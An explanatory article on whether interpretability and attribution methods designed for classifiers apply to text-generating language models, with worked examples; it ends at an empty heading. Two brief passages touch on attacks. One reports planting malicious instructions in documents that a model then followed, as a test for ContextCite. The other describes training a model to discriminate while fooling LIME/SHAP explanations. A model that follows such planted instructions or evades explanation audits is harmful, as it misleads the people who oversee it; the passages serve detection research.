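# Can interpretability techniques built for fixed-label classifiers carry over to open-ended language models?

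## What methods built for classifiers take for granted

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can check, how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Many of its best-known tools date from 2013 to 2017, when researchers mostly wanted to explain classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are networks that sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, instead write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with no fixed list of permitted answers. Researchers still often use the older tools to study why a language model wrote a particular text. Whether the results are meaningful depends on which features of classifiers the tools rely on.

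Suppose a film review reads "Superb acting, though the plot runs thin," and a classifier with two labels, positive and negative, labels it "positive". A language model given the same review and asked "What did the reviewer think?" might instead write "The reviewer enjoyed the acting but found the plot thin."

### One pass and many passes

The classifier reads the review once and computes a logit, a raw score, for each label. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the logits are 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. The program reports "positive" and the computation ends.

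A language model also turns a text into logits in one pass, but it computes one for every token in its vocabulary, which typically runs to tens of thousands of entries or more. A decoding rule then picks a token. It may take the most probable one, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until the model produces a token that marks the end. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$ as a product over these steps:

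$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

In every factor after the first, the tokens listed after $x$ are the generated prefix, which is the tokens the model has already written. If we count each word as one token and ignore the full stop, the sentence about the film takes ten steps. At the tenth step, the model's input is the review, the question and the nine words it has already written.

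Each step in generating text closely resembles classification, with the vocabulary as the list of labels. Software written for the older methods therefore runs on a language model with little change, and a user can get a plausible-looking answer without noticing that it answers a different question than it would for a classifier.

### Attribution from gradients

Input attribution assigns each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to a chosen output score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), defines the model for this purpose as a function $f$ that returns a single real number. When there are several classes, $f$ is the logit of one target class. Someone therefore has to choose a target score before calculating the attributions. For the film classifier, the logit for "positive" is an easy choice.

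The simplest method differentiates that score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters to the class. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it near the image $I_0$ by its first-order Taylor expansion and used the derivative in place of the weights:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

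Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and $w$ is its derivative with respect to the image's pixels. The magnitudes of $w$, displayed as an image, form a saliency map that shows which pixels would change the class score most if altered slightly. Each map takes one backward pass through the network and is specific to one image and one class. For text, the derivative is with respect to each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network.

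A common refinement multiplies the derivative by the value of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare this to how practitioners inspect linear models, by multiplying each coefficient by its feature value. They also show that the method can fail, using a one-input network that computes $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so both gradient methods give the input no credit, even though the output would have been 0 if the input had been 0.

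Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects derivatives along the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$. The baseline stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a text whose embeddings are all zero. The attribution to input $i$ is

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-input network, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. This is no accident of the example. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the target score on the real input and on the baseline:

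$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

If the "positive" logit is 2.0 for the review and 0.2 for the zero baseline, the scores for the seven words must add up to exactly 1.8. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total each time.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the inputs still depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets ½, and with a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets the full 1. Both answers are valid because they describe different comparisons.

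### Attribution from removal

A second family of methods removes part of the input and measures how the score changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) unified 26 published methods in a framework defined by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effect. For a classifier with several classes, the behaviour measured is often just the output for the class of interest.

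To see how the summaries differ, split the review into two parts and suppose the classifier gives these scores:

| Text the classifier reads | Logit for "positive" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 |
| "Superb acting" | 2.6 |
| "though the plot runs thin" | −0.8 |
| The whole review | 2.0 |

Leave-one-out deletes one part at a time and records the drop in the score. Deleting the praise lowers the logit from 2.0 to −0.8, a contribution of 2.8. Deleting only the complaint raises it from 2.0 to 2.6, a contribution of −0.6. These contributions add up to 2.2, but the whole review moved the score by 1.8, so leave-one-out does not satisfy completeness.

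Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used the same idea on real film reviews. They erased words and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. For the best of their three networks, the most important words included "masterpiece" and "dreadful". Some words had negative importance, meaning that erasing them made the correct label more likely. For example, one negative review called a film flat but praised a "revelatory" performance, and erasing "revelatory" made the negative label more likely.

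LIME removes many random combinations of words and fits a simple model to the results. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set it up, the method looks for the explanation $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z$ is an altered version of the input, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros saying which words survived, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to versions close to the original. The term $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short, for instance by capping the number of words. With a linear $g$, the fitted coefficients are the attributions. The target $f(z)$ is the probability of one class, and when there are several classes LIME explains each separately.

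SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. It averages the effect of adding feature $i$ over every possible set $S$ of features already present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the features in $S$ are known. In the film example, the two parts can be added in either order. The praise adds 2.4 if it comes first and 2.8 if it comes second, an average of 2.6. The complaint adds an average of −0.8. The two averages sum to 1.8, as completeness requires.

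Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call their version of this property local accuracy. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy it along with two further conditions: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature whose contribution grows never loses credit. LIME with its usual settings can violate local accuracy. The exact SHAP formula needs a score for every subset of features, which means 128 subsets for seven words. Beyond about 20 features, exact calculation is generally impractical, so SHAP relies on sampling or other approximations.

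### Concepts and routes inside the model

Concept methods explain predictions using human-named ideas, such as "praise for the acting", instead of words or pixels, and look for a matching direction in the model's internal activations. A classic version measures how much moving along that direction raises a class's score, while a concept bottleneck makes the model compute its prediction from the named concepts.

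A class route is the set of units in a classifier that carries the computation for inputs of one class. For example, a researcher might compare the route for positive reviews with the route for negative ones.

### The same review without a label

When the output to explain is "The reviewer enjoyed the acting but found the plot thin," five things that the film classifier provided automatically are missing, or at least no longer automatic.

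Methods built for classifiers assume, among other things, a short list of outputs fixed in advance. With two labels, a user can compare the evidence for "positive" and "negative" and know that no other outputs are possible. The losing label also provides a natural contrast for asking why the model chose one label rather than the other. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, many of which mean nearly the same thing. Concept scores per class and class routes depend most heavily on a fixed list because both include a class in their definition, and a language model's output layer has no "positive" unit for them to start from. Saliency, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP need only one output to explain, which can be the next token.

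The remaining question for every attribution method is which number should represent the output. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that attribution algorithms need a function that returns a real number, while a language model returns text. The logit of "enjoyed" and the log-probability of the full sentence are both candidates, but neither is as obvious a choice as the "positive" logit was for the classifier. The problem predates chatbots. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on a system that translated English into German, and they computed a separate attribution for each output token. As one would hope, the German "morgen" was attributed mostly to "morning".

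Translation suits this treatment because words in the output often correspond to words in the input, which need not be true of an answer to a question. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library that covers both classification and generation, treats each generated token as a separate prediction, so the attributions form a table of inputs against outputs. For the film sentence, seven words of review and ten words of answer give a table of 70 entries, not counting the words of the question. Completeness can still hold for each output token, but the attributions then account only for the score of that token, such as "thin" or "but". A reader who wants to know why the model summarised the review this way has to combine these separate explanations.

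A classifier's output also never becomes part of its input. In generation, as Nguyen points out, each token is an output when the model writes it and an input from then on. By the time the model writes the last word, "thin", it has already written "but found the plot", which makes an unflattering adjective likely whatever the review said. Suppose a researcher deletes "thin" from the review to measure its effect. If the model's first nine words stay in place, the probability of a final "thin" may fall only a little. If the model starts afresh, it may write a different sentence, perhaps with no tenth word to compare. Researchers using gradient methods face the same choice, since they must decide which tokens can receive credit. Deletion and gradient methods both work smoothly on classifiers because all the candidate causes exist before the output does.

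Labels also sort examples into groups. A researcher who wants the class route for positive reviews collects a few hundred of them and looks for the units they share. Concept methods that report which ideas matter to a class need a similar collection. Attribution can explain a single input without one, but people often need a collection to support the conclusions they draw from the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting". The case against the classifier became much stronger when they found that the word appeared in 22% of the training examples and that 99% of those were labeled "Atheism". If the language model is given a thousand film reviews, it may write a thousand different sentences. Someone can sort them by, for example, whether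 they mention the acting, but that grouping is the researcher's choice, and another researcher could defend a different one.

Finally, a classifier makes a single prediction, so explaining the "positive" logit explains all of the behaviour under study. The film sentence contains ten predictions, and the interesting choice may not be made in any one of them. An attribution for "thin" does little to explain why the answer brings up the plot at all, which the model had largely settled by the time it wrote "but". A class route describes only one pass through the network, while the sentence took ten. Gradient and removal methods rest on the same assumption, because each calculation explains one score at one point.

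When the decoding rule draws tokens at random, the same prompt can yield a different answer on the next run. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) lists this lack of a fixed output among the obstacles to reusing counterfactual explanations, which search for an input change that would alter the result. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models "largely an open problem" and cite the same obstacle, along with the computing resources that gradients require in very large models and uncertainty about whether the unit to explain should be a token, a span or a whole document.

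These problems don't arise when a language model is used as a classifier, for example by asking it to label a review with the single word "positive" or "negative" and comparing the logits of those two tokens. The list of possible answers is short, one score represents the answer, there is no generated prefix, reviews can be sorted by label, and there is only one prediction to explain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score a generated text by the average log-probability of its tokens, and for a one-token text their formula reduces to the score already used for text classification. A good result for SHAP on a language model that sorts reviews this way is therefore evidence about classification, not about open-ended text. If the model writes out some reasoning before its one-word verdict, however, the problem of the generated prefix returns.

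## Four views on whether the methods carry over

Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter, and their positions fall into roughly four overlapping groups. Some apply the older methods to one generated token at a time and think the main adjustment is choosing which score to explain. Others use the same methods but argue that the results have no definite meaning until someone states the question they are meant to answer. A third group would rather study the computation inside the model, or train models with readable internals. A fourth thinks attribution was unreliable even for classifiers.

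### Each token as a classification

The case for carrying the methods over rests on the resemblance between classification and a single step of generation. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, conclude from it that any attribution method made for classifiers can explain the token that the model chooses at that step. The method $\mathcal{M}$ takes the model $f_\theta$, the chosen token $x_t$ and all the tokens before it, and returns one score for each earlier token:

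$$\mathcal{M}: \big(f_\theta,\ x_t,\ (x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\big) \mapsto (s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

This definition does not depend on the number of labels, so it applies to the logit of "enjoyed" just as it does to the logit of "positive".

For longer outputs, Monteiro Paes and colleagues extend LIME and SHAP with what they call a scalarizer, a function that turns the generated text into a number. To limit the computation for long inputs, they score large pieces first and then smaller ones, using algorithms whose number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of pieces.

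The practical argument for this view is that the software already exists. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, added an interface for language models in 2023. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates it on the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The user marks the parts of the prompt to score, here the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun, and supplies replacements such as "Sarah" for "Dave" and "doctor" for "lawyer". By default, the score for a continuation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A Shapley analysis of this prompt gave "Dave" and "His" positive scores for golfing and negative scores for cooking, which is useful to a developer checking a model for gender bias.

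Captum's documentation, *LLM Attribution Classes*, describes the language-model interface as a wrapper around an existing attribution method. Users can wrap leave-one-out, Shapley values, LIME or KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a model as LIME does. With LIME and KernelSHAP, the wrapper scores the continuation only as a whole, not token by token.

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) built the *Inseq* library because most earlier work on attribution had dealt with classification. Inseq returns a table of inputs against outputs. Users can explain the text the model wrote or supply a different text for the library to score. They can also replace the usual logit or probability with another target, such as the difference between the probabilities of two tokens. For models that read the source text and write the output in separate components, as many translation systems do,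 a setting controls whether the generated prefix receives credit.

Sarti and colleagues applied a gradient method to the internal layers of GPT-2, an early language model, to find where it retrieves facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. Their results closely matched those of an earlier study that altered the model's activations directly. The gradient method needed only one forward and one backward pass per example, but it lacks the causal guarantees of direct intervention.

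Interpreto goes furthest in treating the two tasks alike. Poché and colleagues offer ten attribution methods through one interface, and the user passes in class numbers for a classifier or output tokens for a language model. In both cases the default target is the logit, because softmax makes each probability depend on all the other scores. The library's tools for finding concepts in a model's activations also work for both tasks.

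People who work this way acknowledge that classifier methods have substantial limits. Walker and Ewetz think that explaining each step separately is not enough, because the prompt also influences later tokens through the tokens the model has already written. They apply a classifier method at every step and link the results in a graph. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that most attribution methods were designed for encoder models, which read a whole text at once, and that the linear approximations in these methods miss much of what happens during generation. They still score input tokens, but add second derivatives and a measure of the information lost when a token is masked.

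The toolkit builders are cautious too. Miglani and colleagues warn that deleting single tokens can produce text unlike the model's usual input, so they let users choose natural replacements. Sarti and colleagues note that researchers still dispute the faithfulness of these methods, and they advise against using Inseq's explanations in high-risk settings.

### Scores that need a stated question

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gave an early sign that running a method might not be enough. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Standard gradient methods often give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to other such verbs. Yin and Neubig argue that a single explanation of "barking" mixes the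 evidence for its part of speech, tense and meaning.

One suggestion is to name a foil, the alternative output in a "why this rather than that?" question. For the same input and output, the explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

Nguyen extends this point beyond the choice of foil. In a generative model, he argues, an attribution score has no fixed meaning of its own, and an "attribution contract" should state what the score is supposed to explain. The contract has five parts:

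- the score, meaning the number to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what is held fixed, meaning anything that stays in the model's input at its real value but that the method does not vary
- the output, such as one token or a whole answer
- the generation process that produced the output
- the features eligible for credit

The table below fills in the contract for the film classifier and for two questions about the language model's sentence, "The reviewer enjoyed the acting but found the plot thin."

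| Part of the contract | Why did the classifier choose "positive"? | Why did "thin" come next? | How did the prompt shape the whole sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "positive" | Log-probability of "thin", given everything before it | Log-probability of the sentence, given the prompt |
| Held fixed | Nothing | Nothing | The sentence as written |
| Output | The label | "thin" | All ten words |
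| Generation process | One pass | Ten passes, each reading the words already written | Ten passes, each reading the words already written |
| Eligible for credit | The review | The review, the question and the nine earlier words | The review and the question |

Almost every entry in the classifier's column is fixed, because a classifier makes one prediction in one pass and doesn't take its own output as input. Researchers only have to choose the score, which could be the logit instead of the log-probability, and they usually follow convention.

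For the language model, both of the other columns are reasonable. A researcher could also explain "thin" while holding the nine earlier words fixed and giving credit only to the prompt. Nguyen calls this a prompt-conditioned question. The earlier words still affect the probability of "thin", but the attributions describe what the prompt contributes given those words.

The generation process needs its own entry because some language models do not write from left to right. Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and refine it over many stages. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a researcher can ask at which stage the answer became fixed. That question does not apply to a classifier that makes one pass.

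As a result, methods that look like competitors may be explaining different things. Nguyen sorts several tools this way and says that Inseq and Captum typically explain the next token and can assign credit to the generated prefix. That seems a poor fit for Captum's removal methods, whose users score parts of the prompt against the log-probability of a whole continuation, as in the last column of the table. If a specialist can misclassify a popular tool, its users probably can too, which supports the case for writing the contract down.

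In Nguyen's experiments, changing one part of the contract often changed the ranking of the most important prompt tokens. He concedes that his list of settings is incomplete and that a contract doesn't determine which question a researcher should ask. A clear question also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so each contract needs a test suited to it.

Nguyen works at Guide Labs, a company that trains language models with named concepts inside them, and he co-wrote the paper on its model, Steerling-8B. The contract paper describes its views as the author's own. Its main argument is about definitions, which readers can check, and does not depend on models like Steerling-8B being better. The company's interest matters more for the claim that explaining ordinary models after training cannot be made reliable.

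### Looking inside the model, or building a different one

Attribution connects the input to the output and leaves out what happens in between. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, says that saliency maps can reveal sensitivity without explaining mechanism. *Week 7*, a Bau Lab course page on attribution, likewise says that the method identifies what a model used but not how the model processed it. In the film example, a high score for "plot" would show that the word mattered, but not whether the model had recognised a complaint, copied a phrase or followed a habit of mentioning one good point and one bad one.

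Researchers who find this unsatisfying have gone in two directions. The first is mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines partly by its aim of uncovering the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare the work to biology, because nobody deliberately programmed the mechanisms in either case. On this view, researchers should discover a model's parts by studying it rather than start from a list of output labels.

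In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) train a more interpretable substitute to imitate some components of a language model, then replace those components with it. They trace how the substitute's features influence one another on a chosen prompt, which produces a graph of the computation. The method needs no class or collection of similar examples. With *circuit-tracer*, a software package based on this work, users can also set a feature to a new value and see how the output changes, so they can test a proposed mechanism directly.

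This approach still depends partly on the output. The graphs in *circuit-tracer* end at output logits, so a user still has to choose which token to explain, and each graph covers one step of generation. The features are also open to dispute. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that a model's activity can be divided into learned features in more than one way, which leaves the mechanism underdetermined. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges that the field lacks a clear account of what a feature is, but argues that even confused concepts can be useful in practice.

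The second direction is to train a different kind of model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the Guide Labs paper on Steerling-8B, attributes the failures of existing methods to ordinary training, which rewards only good predictions. Such training does not reward a model for organising its activations into meaningful units or for responding sensibly when a word is missing.

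Madsen and colleagues accept that each of the usual tools can succeed, but object that nothing in ordinary training guarantees it. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while people usually want to know what would happen if a word were removed. Deleting the word can give the model an input unlike its training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large set of features with only a few active at once, can find different features when training starts from different random numbers.

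They call a model inherently interpretable if its training makes a chosen type of attribution meet five conditions. The variables that receive credit must take part in computing the output. The attribution must predict what happens when someone changes those variables, and training must have prepared the model for changes of that kind. The human description of each variable must be accurate. Together, the variables must account for at least a stated share of the prediction, with the rest reported openly. The condition about prediction has a simple form:

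$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the actual change in the logit of token $y$, $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change predicted from the attribution, and $\xi$ is the permitted error. For example, if the concept "praise for acting" has an attribution of +1.2 to the logit of "enjoyed", removing the concept should lower that logit by about 1.2.

For input tokens, this approach keeps leave-one-out, a classifier-era method. Madsen and colleagues define a token's contribution as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces the token. They change the model instead, using one trained on masked text throughout, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. They therefore disagree with the toolkit builders less about the calculation than about which models it suits.

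Yang (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, with no stated connection to Guide Labs. Yang is concerned with AI agents that take actions, such as a customer-service system that issues refunds. An explanation given after the refund is issued comes too late to prevent a mistake. Yang wants models to expose several readable checkpoints during their computation, such as the proposed refund amount, that a person can inspect and change. A single concept bottleneck would show only one stage. Yang thinks making every part readable would go too far, because models store more concepts than they have dimensions and would lose much of that capacity.

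Madsen and colleagues guarantee only the specified attributions and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. They also warn that a variable labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, so the label could mislead even if the numbers are right. Yang admits that most existing models of the proposed kind are small and confined to one domain, and that nobody has built a symbolic vocabulary broad enough for a general-purpose model. In practice, someone who needs to explain a model that another company has already trained may also be unable to retrain it.

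### An older problem

Comparing classifiers with language models can make the older methods look better than they were. Sarpong and Commey write that attribution for large language models "inherits the same issues" as attribution for other models, along with new complications. One inherited issue is that attribution methods disagree with each other. They report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 means that two methods ranked the features identically, and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated.

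An explanation may also not depend on the model in the right way. Some methods fail a basic sanity check because their maps hardly change when a researcher randomises the model's parameters. With gradient methods, a barely visible change to an image can transform the map but leave the prediction almost the same. LIME and KernelSHAP create artificial inputs that people can exploit. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues showing how to train a model that discriminates on real data but behaves differently on those inputs, so that its explanations look harmless. There is also a proof that no attribution method can have every property people would like.

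*EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts many hundreds of papers on these methods but finds problems with both their evaluation and their performance, so the size of the literature is not much reassurance.

If this view is right, a poor explanation of generated text does not show that generation caused the problem. A fairer test would be to use the same method on the same language model twice, once when it outputs a one-word label and once when it writes a full answer. Only the difference between the two results could be evidence that the method does not carry over.

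Sarpong and Commey argue that many reported disagreements between attribution methods come from comparing methods that calculate different things, and they do not conclude that attribution is useless. Before concluding that two methods disagree, they say, a researcher should check that both explain the same score, divide the input into the same features, use matching baselines and definitions of a missing feature, and have small approximation errors. They also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which begins with the model and the score. Their position is close to Nguyen's, although their argument also applies to classifiers. The history of unreliable attribution cannot explain every difficulty with language models, because their attributions are divided between the prompt and the generated prefix, and a classifier has no such prefix.

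### Where the views part

Everyone who uses attribution agrees that someone has to choose which score to explain. A toolkit's default is good enough if reasonable choices give similar results, but if they don't, a heatmap published without its target score is hard to interpret. A related dispute is whether to credit the prompt's tokens or the model's own. Walker and Ewetz want to trace influence through the model's own words back to the prompt, while Nguyen thinks the right treatment of those words depends on the question.

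The case for reusing old methods also relies on their guarantees and tests. The completeness guarantee and deletion tests were reasons to trust attribution on classifiers, so it matters whether they hold for language models and whether they justified that trust even for classifiers.

Among methods that look inside the model, concept methods often measured how much an idea mattered to a class, and it is not obvious that they can work without classes. Methods that traced a class's route through the network might trace a task's circuit instead, but only if different tasks have their own routes through a language model. Retraining models with named concepts would be the most expensive option, and it is hard to justify if existing models can be explained well enough. If they can't, the expense of retraining and any loss of ability become central to the decision.

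## Choosing a number to stand for a generated text

Attribution methods explain a number, and there are several ways to turn a generated answer into one. A researcher can score one token or the whole answer, use logits or probabilities, or compare the answer with what the model writes after a change to the prompt. In published comparisons, these scores produce rankings that agree only moderately, even when the model, prompt and attribution method stay the same.

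### Three scores for one token

Suppose the language model has written "The reviewer" and now picks "enjoyed". An attribution depends on how the score responds to changes in the input, and the token's logit, probability and log probability respond differently, even though sorting the vocabulary by any of them gives the same order.

Let $z_k$ be the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. Under softmax, the log-probability of the chosen token $y$ is

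$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

The gradient of a token's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the token logits. A word that raises every logit equally therefore gets credit for the logit of "enjoyed" but not for its log-probability.

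The two scores can produce opposite rankings. In the example below, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the numbers show how fast each logit rises as we scale up the embedding of one word in the review.

| Word in the review | "enjoyed" (probability 0.5) | "loved" (0.4) | "disliked" (0.1) | Weighted average | Effect on log-probability of "enjoyed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb" | 2.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
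| "thin" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

"Superb" matters four times as much as "thin" when the target is the logit of "enjoyed", but "thin" matters more when the target is the word's log-probability. Both results are correct. "Superb" raises the logit of "enjoyed" but raises that of its rival "loved" even more, while "thin" favours the milder "enjoyed" over "loved".

The gradient of the probability is $p_y$ times the gradient of the log-probability. At any single point, that multiplier is the same for every word, so a plain gradient method ranks the words identically for both scores. Integrated Gradients, however, adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline, and $p_y$ changes along the path. Where "enjoyed" is very unlikely, the path adds almost nothing to the attribution for its probability but can add a lot to the attribution for its log-probability.

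Nguyen measured how much the choice of score matters. He ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, using 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset. The model always took the most probable next token and wrote answers of up to 16 tokens. For each answer, he changed only the score and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens.

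| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap among the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Attributions for the log-probability and the probability agreed least, although a plain gradient would have ranked the tokens identically for both. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the path that Integrated Gradients uses. Some of it may also be numerical error, since the attributions on this model did not reliably add up to the change in the score. The experiment covers one method and short factual answers, so the exact correlations may differ in other settings. Still, they are low enough that Interpreto, which defaults to the logit, and Captum, which defaults to the log-probability, could give quite different heatmaps for the same token.

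### Scoring a whole answer

For a longer answer, the natural score is the log-probability of the entire text, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the average instead:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ is the original answer, and $x$ can be the original prompt or an altered one. When $\ell = 1$, $S$ is the classifier's log-probability. $S$ is an average to correct for length, and it uses log-probabilities because they tend to respond more linearly than probabilities to changes in the input.

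Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can make an important sentence look unimportant. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and removing one sentence from the prompt cuts the probability of the first token from 0.5 to 0.1 but leaves the other two unchanged. The summed log-probability falls by $\ln 5$, or about 1.61, and the average falls by a third of that, about 0.54. In a 30-token answer, the same change to one token would lower the average by only about 0.05.

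This doesn't change how sentences rank within a single answer, because every sentence's score shrinks by the same factor. It matters when comparing scores between answers or applying one threshold to every answer.

Summing also gives small stylistic effects as much weight, token for token, as a decision about content, and a change of scale can't fix this. If removing a second sentence made every token in the 30-token answer about 6% less likely, each log-probability would fall by about 0.06, for a total of 1.8, and that sentence would outrank the one that changed the first token. But if the first token is "Yes" and the rest is routine explanation, most readers would want to know what led to the "Yes". Increases in some tokens' log-probabilities can also cancel decreases in others.

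One solution is to let the user select the part of the answer that matters. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for answers based on supplied documents. The user selects any continuous stretch of the answer, and the target is the probability of that stretch given the documents, the question and the answer up to that point. The method then scores each source, usually a sentence in the documents.

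ContextCite works much like LIME. It removes random subsets of the sentences and records the probability $P$ of the selected text each time. It then converts each probability to $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, because a straight-line model can predict values below 0 or above 1, which are impossible for a probability. For long passages $P$ is tiny, so the converted score is almost the same as the summed log-probability. Finally, it fits a linear model by minimising

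$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(g_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

where $g_j$ is the converted score on run $j$, $v_{ji}$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if not, and $b$ is a constant. The weights $w_i$ are the attributions. The last term, controlled by $\lambda$, pushes most weights to zero.

Because of that penalty, the method needs few runs. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite used only 32 altered versions of it. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 observations, but two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it was common for only a few sentences to matter when a model summarised news or answered questions.

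The ContextCite paper tested its method on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One test removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the log-probability of the statement dropped. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and similarity of meaning. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

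Both tests measure the probability that ContextCite learns to predict, which gives it an advantage over attention and similarity. Its results on practical tasks depend less on that probability. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in a document and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Language models also judged the accuracy of their own answers better when given only the top-ranked sentences instead of the full context.

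These scores identify what led to a statement, which may not be what supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a good attribution should point to the misread sentence, whereas someone looking for a conventional citation might find no source that supports the statement.

### When only the text is available

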